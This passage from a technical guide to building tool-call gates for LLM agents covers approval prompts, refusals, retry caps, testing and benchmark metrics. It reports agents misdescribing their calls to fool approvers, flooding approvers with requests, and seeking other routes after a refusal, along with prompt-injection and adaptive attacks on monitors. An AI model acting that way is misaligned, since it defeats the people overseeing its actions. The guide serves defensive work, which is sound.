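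People seem to pay more attention to decisions that are broader and less frequent. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though they may dislike the design rather than see a danger. Approving a plan doesn't determine the arguments of later calls, so the gate still has to check them.

Sandboxing and limited standing permissions can both reduce the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that prompts fell by 84% when commands could run inside a sandbox without one. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as one folder, so that a hasty click doesn't approve every use of the tool. Standing permission for payments could similarly fix the recipient and cap the amount.

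The gate should also limit how many approval requests an agent can make. None of the seven products that Kodathala and colleagues could test for this did so, and in five of them a single model turn could produce 20 requests. Their own gateway shows one request at a time in each session, merges identical ones, and locks the agent out after three rejections. Even with these limits, repeated requests wore down a simulated approver in 45% to 60% of trials. This is another reason to refuse a forbidden call rather than offer it for approval.

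### What the person must see

An approval prompt can fail even if someone reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command instead of its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

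For the exports, a useful card might read:

```text
Delete folder: /srv/shop/exports/2025
Contents: 1,840 files, 12 GB
Can be undone: no, there is no backup
The agent asked for: "exports/last-year"
```

The card should list every recipient, account or path the call affects, in canonical form, and flag anything unusual, such as a first payment to this recipient or an account number that came from an email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action.

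Leaving the agent's own explanation off the approval card is safer. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believed whatever the agent wrote. When the agent described its calls falsely, attacks succeeded in 54% of cases, even though the card also showed the correct details. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. These figures rest on assumptions about how people behave, not on observations of people. The language models in the same study weren't affected by the explanation when they also had the correct details.

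### What to do after a failed check

| Response | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The arguments are malformed, or a rule forbids the call | The model looks for another way to get the same effect |
| Hold | The call is complete but needs approval | The approver doesn't read the request or doesn't answer |
| Ask | Two or more values fit the user's words | Frequent questions annoy the user |
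| Correct silently | The change can't affect the purpose of the call | The tool does something that nobody asked for |

Silently correcting an invalid value is usually the worst response for high-impact parameters. Suppose a user wants to delete backups older than 90 days, but the model calls `delete_backups` with 0, and the tool's minimum is 30. If the gate raises the value to 30, the tool deletes 370 of the 400 backups instead of the 310 the user wanted deleted. If the gate rejects the call, the model can try again with 90. The gate can safely lower a program's time limit, but it should return the value it used to the model.

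A refusal has to give the model enough information to correct an honest mistake. Zhang and colleagues have their helper model name the invalid argument and explain the problem without suggesting a value. This is a good rule for a gate too, because a model may copy a suggested recipient or path whether or not the user meant it. AWS recommends returning the type of failure without internal details of the system. For the backups, the error could be:

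```json
{
  "status": "refused",
  "argument": "older_than_days",
  "reason": "The value is below the minimum in the schema.",
  "may_retry": true
}
```

If a deployment rule forbids the call, `may_retry` should be false and the reason should be brief, for example "This agent may not delete from this bucket." A longer explanation could help an attacker work out the rules, so the details belong in the log. With each refusal, Anthropic also instructs Claude to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block.

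### Limiting retries

On a set of simple tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 92.25% without retries in Gecko to 96.50% with up to three, and most of the gain came from the first retry. The average time per task rose from 7.54 to 18.11 seconds. The feedback covered the whole task as well as the arguments, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that one or two retries are enough for most errors of form.

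A cap on attempts also limits an attacker. If a gate stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, allowing three attempts instead of 25 reduces the attacker's chance of getting at least one through from 72% to 14%.

Claude Code's automatic mode stops after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session and asks the user what to do. If it is running without a user, it ends the process. Any such limit should count refusals across all of the agent's tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for other routes after a refusal, which is unwelcome if the user objected to the action itself. If an employee refuses to let the agent delete a folder, a shell command that deletes the same folder should count as a second attempt. The gate can use the canonical form to recognise the same folder under a different name.

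### When the gate itself fails

A gate that crashes, runs out of time or can't load its rules must refuse the call. Otherwise, anyone who found an input that crashed the gate could bypass all its rules. In the Python example, the gate refuses the call if any error occurs before the tool runs. When the gate is a separate service, the agent program must also treat a missing answer as a refusal. A gate waiting for a person's reply must refuse the call if none comes.

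The drawback is that the agent stops working whenever the gate does, so people need another way to do anything urgent, such as a keypad for the front door or an administrator's own login.

### Aegis, a gate in front of many agents

Aegis, which Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe, puts several of these layers into one open-source program. It intercepts tool calls from 14 kinds of agent software and handles each call in three stages:

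1. It collects all the text in the arguments, including text inside nested objects.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known types of attack and assigns a level of risk.
3. It applies the operator's policies, written in JSON Schema, and then allows, blocks or holds the call.

If a call contains too much text or too many nested levels to examine fully, Aegis treats it as suspicious instead of checking only part of it. When Aegis holds a call, the agent pauses, and a reviewer has up to five minutes to read the full arguments and decide.

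In a test of 1,000 calls on a local machine, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 95% of the delays were under 14.7 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time a reviewer takes. Yuan and colleagues estimate that a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay Aegis adds.

Aegis wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries that contained an "or" condition, which resembled a known attack. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls a day would have two or three of them blocked. An operator can fix these cases with an exception for the database tool, while keeping the policy on for every other tool.

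Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but Yuan and colleagues assembled the set from known techniques and acknowledge that new variants may get through. The pattern stage is a ban list, so an operator who uses Aegis for high-impact parameters should add policies that state what each tool may do. Aegis also can't stop calls that bypass the software it intercepts.

Aegis signs each log entry and includes a hash of the previous one, so an auditor can detect a later change to any entry. The log covers only calls that passed through Aegis, so an investigator would have to look for any others in the tools' own records.

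## Testing the checks and measuring their cost

A gate fails when it lets a dangerous call through or refuses a legitimate one. A developer can find many faults of both kinds by sending prepared calls straight to the gate, without a model. These tests run in milliseconds and give the same result every time.

Tests that include a model are less predictable. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, planted faults in 1,191 agent runs and found that the same fault can produce a different test in each run, because the agent's choices determine which contrary evidence it sees. If the model never makes the call, the run doesn't test the gate.

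### A test plan for one tool

The tight schema for `delete_backups` and the rule about the production bucket suggest these tests:

| What the test covers | The gate should accept | The gate should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of the age limit | 30 | 29, 0 and −1 |
| Upper bound of the age limit | 3650 | 3651 |
| Length of the bucket name | 3 and 63 characters | 2 and 64 characters |
| Type of the age limit | `90` | `"90"`, `90.5` and `null` |
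| Fields | All three | Any one missing, or an extra `dryRun` |
| Production bucket | A preview | A real run |

Values at the bounds are worth testing because a programmer can easily write "less than" instead of "at most". A test with exactly $500 would have exposed this mistake in AWS's sample refund rule.

Each test call that the gate should refuse should differ from an accepted call in only one way. If a call with a missing field also has an age limit of 0, the gate may refuse it because of the age limit, and the test will pass even if nothing checks for missing fields. The test should also compare the reason for the refusal with the expected one.

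A gate should make the same decision for equivalent spellings of an argument. In Ana's notes, `plans/march.txt` and `./plans/march.txt` are the same file, so a gate that accepts only one of them is faulty. To build a test set of this kind for CARE, their command checker, Liu and colleagues rewrote each of 50 dangerous commands in five ways. CARE's fixed rules handled some kinds of rewriting better than others, so a developer should look at the results for each kind separately.

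People tend to test the cases they thought of when they wrote the rule. A program can generate others. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this purpose, a test of the age limit looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(days=st.integers(-10, 5000), dry_run=st.booleans())
def test_age_limit(days, dry_run):
    call = {
        "bucket": "shop-staging",
        "older_than_days": days,
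        "dry_run": dry_run,
    }
    assert gate_accepts(call) == (30 <= days <= 3650)
```

For a file tool, the developer can generate paths and links in a throwaway folder, let the tool write, and then check that nothing outside the allowed folder has changed. This tests the gate and the tool together, and the developer doesn't have to work out the right decision for each path.

### Comparing the gate with the program behind it

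The gate and the tool may read the same argument differently. JSON Schema counts 90.0 as an integer, for example, but the tool's programming language may not. If a call contains the same field twice, one JSON parser may keep the first value and another the last. A developer can look for such differences in three steps:

1. Send a call to the gate and save the canonical form it approves.
2. Run the tool on the same call in a sandbox that records which files it opens and which programs it starts.
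3. Report any file or program that the approved form doesn't include.

Li ran a test of this type by comparing command options with the real programs. A mismatch needs fixing even if the tested call was harmless, because another call could reach an important file through the same mismatch.

Every past failure should become a permanent test that recreates the circumstances as well as the arguments. In the accident with 614 links, the path looked fine, so a test of the path alone would miss the problem. When an operator corrects a false block, the developer should save as tests both the harmless call that the gate must now accept and the dangerous call that the rule is meant to stop.

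Some tests should stay hidden from whoever writes the rules. Liu and colleagues divided 1,862 commands into 1,313 for tuning CARE and 549 for testing it. They kept commands from the same template in the same set, since a near copy of a tuning example would make the test too easy.

### What to count and what to divide by

Once the gate passes these tests, the developer can run the agent on whole tasks, with and without the gate.

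| Measure | Count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | State-changing calls that ran and broke the policy | All state-changing calls that ran |
| Attack success | Attacked runs in which the attacker's goal was met | All attacked runs |
| Completion without an attack | Runs in which the agent finished the user's task | All runs without an attack |
| Completion under attack | Attacked runs in which the agent finished the task without harmful side effects | All attacked runs |
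| False-block rate | Legitimate calls that the gate refused | All legitimate calls |
| Approval rate | Calls that the gate held for a person | All calls |
| Delay | Time the gate adds to a call | Report the median and the slowest 1% |

The counts should appear beside the percentages. Suppose an agent attempts 100 changes, 10 of which break the policy. A gate that refuses 5 of those 10, along with 60 legitimate changes, halves the number of violations but raises the violation rate from 10% to 14% (5 of the 35 changes it allows).

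Attack success rates alone are misleading, because guards that stop similar numbers of attacks can differ in how many tasks they let the agent complete. *CT0* (2026) reports a comparison of guards on AgentDojo. One guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 of 64, but also reduced completed tasks from 23 to 13 of 32. With another, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 tasks.

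The share of refusals that are mistakes differs from the false-block rate because it also depends on how common dangerous calls are. In CARE's test, 40% of the commands were dangerous and 98% of its refusals were correct. If only 10 of every 10,000 commands were dangerous, the same detection and false-block rates would lead CARE to stop about 8 dangerous commands and 91 harmless ones, so 92% of its refusals would be mistakes. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that scores on their balanced test sets don't carry over to a deployment.

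An average can also hide long delays. CARE's mean delay was 2.32 milliseconds and its median 0.24, but the slowest 1% of commands were delayed by over 50 milliseconds, mostly because a language model had to judge them. Users would not notice delays this short, but a gate that waits for a person's approval can have a similar median and a far longer maximum.

### How small false-block rates add up

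A false-block rate of 1% sounds low. But an agent may make 40 calls in one task, and each call may pass through five checks, which makes 200 decisions. If each check wrongly refuses a fraction p of legitimate calls and the errors are independent, then:

share of tasks with at least one false block = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

| False blocks per check | Tasks with at least one false block |
|---|---|
| 1% | 87% |
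| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.026% | 5% |

In practice, false blocks cluster because the same rule tends to refuse the same kind of work, so they would affect fewer tasks but occur several times in each. A refusal also doesn't have to end a task, since the agent can often find another way to complete it.

Liu and colleagues measured this effect on 300 harmless shell tasks. Granite Guardian, a general safety model used as a command checker, refused 131 times when the agent had one attempt per task and 529 times when it had up to five turns. With up to five turns, the agent completed 49% of the tasks, compared with 65% without a guard. CARE caused four refusals under the same turn limit and didn't lower the completion rate.

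### AgentDojo and τ²-bench as instruments

AgentDojo produces three of these measures. For each user task, a function inspects the agent's answer and the state of the simulated accounts, mailboxes and calendars before and after the run. A similar function checks each attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose ordinary code for these checks because a hidden instruction that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge.

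Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs of a task and an attacker's goal. According to *SecOPD* (2026), 560 of the pairs are office work, 144 banking, 140 travel and 105 Slack. The overall attack success rate therefore depends mostly on office work. If a gate stopped every attack except half of those in banking, that rate would be 7.6%, so a developer should report the four areas separately. *SecOPD* also notes that one run can count both as a completed task and as a successful attack.

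The definition of a successful attack is particularly important when testing argument checks. *Render Before Reading* (2026) distinguishes a strict count, which includes only attacks that achieve the attacker's goal with the required arguments, from a relaxed count, which also includes harmful calls with wrong or incomplete arguments. If an injected instruction asks for a payment of $500 and the agent sends $50, the attack may count as failed under the strict definition even though the user has lost money.

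In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays the customer and a program scores each task by criteria such as the final contents of the database. The benchmark also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task.

τ²-bench has no attacker, so it can't measure attack success. It doesn't directly count policy violations either. An agent that changes the right booking without asking for confirmation leaves the database in the correct state. To measure violations, as in *NOMOS*, a developer needs a separate program that checks every state-changing call.

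The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% of the retail conversations they examined and 16% of the telecom ones. Critical errors appeared in 12% of the retail conversations and 6% of the telecom ones. Some tasks therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the agent or its gate, so a change of one or two percentage points in the completion rate means little.

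Both benchmarks supply correct sequences of calls for their tasks. A developer can send these calls through the gate and count every refusal as a false block, as long as the gate also receives the user's words and any earlier results its rules need.

### Tests for shells, files and home devices

AgentDojo has no shell, code-execution tools or home devices, and its files are records in simulated applications rather than paths on a disk. τ²-bench covers customer records, bookings and phone settings. Neither benchmark can therefore test whether a gate resolves a file link correctly or protects a door.

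Several benchmarks from 2026 fill part of this gap. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects. In some tasks, the project contains hostile instructions. In others, the agent can do a legitimate task in a safe or a dangerous way, or a note in the project warns against the obvious command. Resetting a database, for example, may be routine on a test system but disastrous on a live one.

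Hu and colleagues use a program to examine the agent's commands and the changes they made, and to separate safe work from needless refusals. All 13 models had a harmful violation rate above 54%, and none completed more than 31.0% of tasks safely. These models, which include GPT-5.4, are no longer the newest. All tool calls pass through one controlled interface, so a developer could add a gate there and repeat the test. The gate couldn't prevent every violation, because Hu and colleagues also count dangerous advice that the agent gives without acting on it.

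CARE's test sets cover single shell commands. One set contains 170 harmless commands that look dangerous, such as ones that delete temporary files, and is useful for finding false blocks. *ShellBench* (2026) lists other tests, including OS-Harm, which has 150 desktop tasks that cover misuse, prompt injection and serious mistakes.

*SMH-Bench* (2026) has 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. Its simulator rejects arguments with the wrong type, range or option, then checks that the right devices changed and the others did not. This makes it a good test of whether a gate interferes with ordinary commands, but it contains no attacks. The small *PromptShield Home* pilot does cover speech that the agent should ignore.

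A developer with a door lock therefore has to write most of the tests. This is manageable for `check_unlock` because the function depends on only five facts. Occupancy has three values (home, away or unknown) and the other facts have two each, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. The gate should allow one, hold one for the PIN and refuse the other 46. A program can test them all in less than a second.

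### What zero successful attacks can show

*NOMOS* reports no successful attacks in 288 banking runs. If the runs were independent and each attack had a chance p of success, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)²⁸⁸. The largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/288) ≈ 1.0%

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials, so the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 1%.

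The runs weren't independent, however, because each pair of task and attacker's goal ran twice. If the second run adds no information, only 144 trials count and the limit rises to 2.1%. The pairs also share nine attackers' goals, seven of which depend on whether the user named the recipient. If only the nine goals counted as separate trials, the limit would be 28%.

The right number of trials is between these extremes, and nobody can calculate it from the results alone. Adding different kinds of attack would improve the evidence more than repeating the same ones.

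A zero attack success rate is also weak evidence that a check works if the model would ignore the attacks anyway. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate to zero, but the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. A developer can test a gate independently of the model by sending the attacker's call directly to the gate.

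### A monitor that worked mainly by not answering

Gurram tested a runtime monitor that makes an agent abstain from answering after a second failed tool call or when its final answer contains a number that appears in none of the tool results. The monitor makes no model calls and takes about 7 microseconds per run.

With GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, which looks like a large improvement. But the agent also abstained on 33.5% of tasks, and an agent that gives fewer answers gives fewer wrong ones. If it had abstained on the same share at random, the expected result would have been:

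55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%

So only about 4 of the 23 points came from choosing the right tasks to abstain on. This advantage disappeared when Gurram rescored the answers with the program that checks executed calls, instead of the crude text comparison behind these figures. The monitor had abstained on 186 tasks that this program could score. Without the monitor, the agent had answered 100 of them wrongly. A random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of this gap is chance variation between runs, but the result gives no reason to prefer the monitor to random abstention.

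Any claim that a gate reduces harm needs the same comparison. *LEANGUARD* provides figures for one. Across six areas of work, its gate reduced task completion without an attack from 60.2% to 24.3%, so about 40% of the successes remained. Refusing tasks at random to the same extent would also leave about 40% of successful attacks:

| Type of attack | Without the gate | Expected from random refusal | With the gate |
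|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, in the user's message | 59.9% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| Indirect, in material the agent reads | 15.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

The gate is far better than random refusal against direct attacks but only slightly better against indirect ones. The middle column is a rough calculation, not a result from the paper. The gate admitted no state-changing call in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded, so a stricter rule on such calls would not have stopped them.

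### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks is written before the gate is built, so the attacks can't be tailored to that gate's weak points, as a real attacker's can. Developers also tend to adjust a gate until it passes the set.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) reports tests in which the fixed attack failed in every scenario, while human testers succeeded in all of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with some of the lowest attack success rates on fixed tests let through up to 50.0% of adaptive attacks.

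Most of those defences rely on a model to recognise or ignore hostile text, and ordinary code may do better. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in application code withstood 15,000 attacks. But that check looked for secrets in the model's answers, which is easier than judging a payment or a path.

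There is still little evidence about gates on tool calls. *guardscope* (2026) identifies only one published adaptive test of a monitor that enforces rules. The monitor, Progent, withstood the attacks, but the test used a single attack template.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more thorough test, in which the tester knows the rules and revises each attempt after seeing the result. The test report then covers the missed attacks, the completed work, the approval requests and the delay. It should also state how many attempts the tester had, because a gate that blocks ten attempts may not block a thousand.

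A failed search for attacks doesn't prove safety. *RAISED* (2026) tried an automatic attack generator, but the generator never received a useful signal about which attempts came closer to succeeding, so the paper makes no claim about attackers who adapt.

Test sets should also include vague requests. In *AutoDojo*, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash agent doing banking tasks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left most decisions to the agent, and in 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. A test with only precise requests would therefore underestimate the risk to users who give vague ones, such as "deal with the bills".

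### After deployment

For every refusal, the log should also record what happened next and the versions of the model, tool and rules. If users often approve a call that the gate held, or get the same work done by hand after a refusal, the rule may be too strict. Arguments can contain passwords and private messages, so the gate should remove these before it writes the log.

An alarm on the refusal rate needs a baseline. If an agent makes 5,000 calls a day and the gate normally refuses 1%, the expected count is 50 refusals a day, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 71. A higher count may mean an attack, a faulty rule or a model update that changed how the agent writes its arguments. Counting refusals separately for each tool and rule makes the alarm more sensitive, since five sudden refusals of calls to a payment tool would be hard to notice in the total. A sharp drop should also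 trigger an alarm, because a fall from 50 refusals a day to none may mean that the gate has stopped checking.

Reviewing refusals won't uncover dangerous calls that the gate allowed, so someone should also read a random sample of allowed state-changing calls, perhaps 50 a week, with more from the tools that can do the most damage.

Exceptions accumulate because each one solves an immediate problem and nobody has a reason to remove it later. Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. When it expires, the owner can check the log for calls that used it.

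Changes to the system call for different tests:

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | Whole tasks, with and without attacks |
| A tool's name, description or schema | The tests for that tool, and whole tasks that use it |
| A rule or an exception | All direct tests, and a replay over recorded sessions |
| A parser, library or operating system | The comparison between the gate and the executing program |

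*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) found that renaming tools considerably changed how often attacks succeeded on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, renaming had little effect on attacks, though it may have changed how many tasks the agent completed.

An improvement elsewhere in the system can also make a check useless. When Gurram's agent program started showing models the parameter schemas, malformed calls largely disappeared. The part of the monitor for detecting failed calls was then triggered in only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random abstention.
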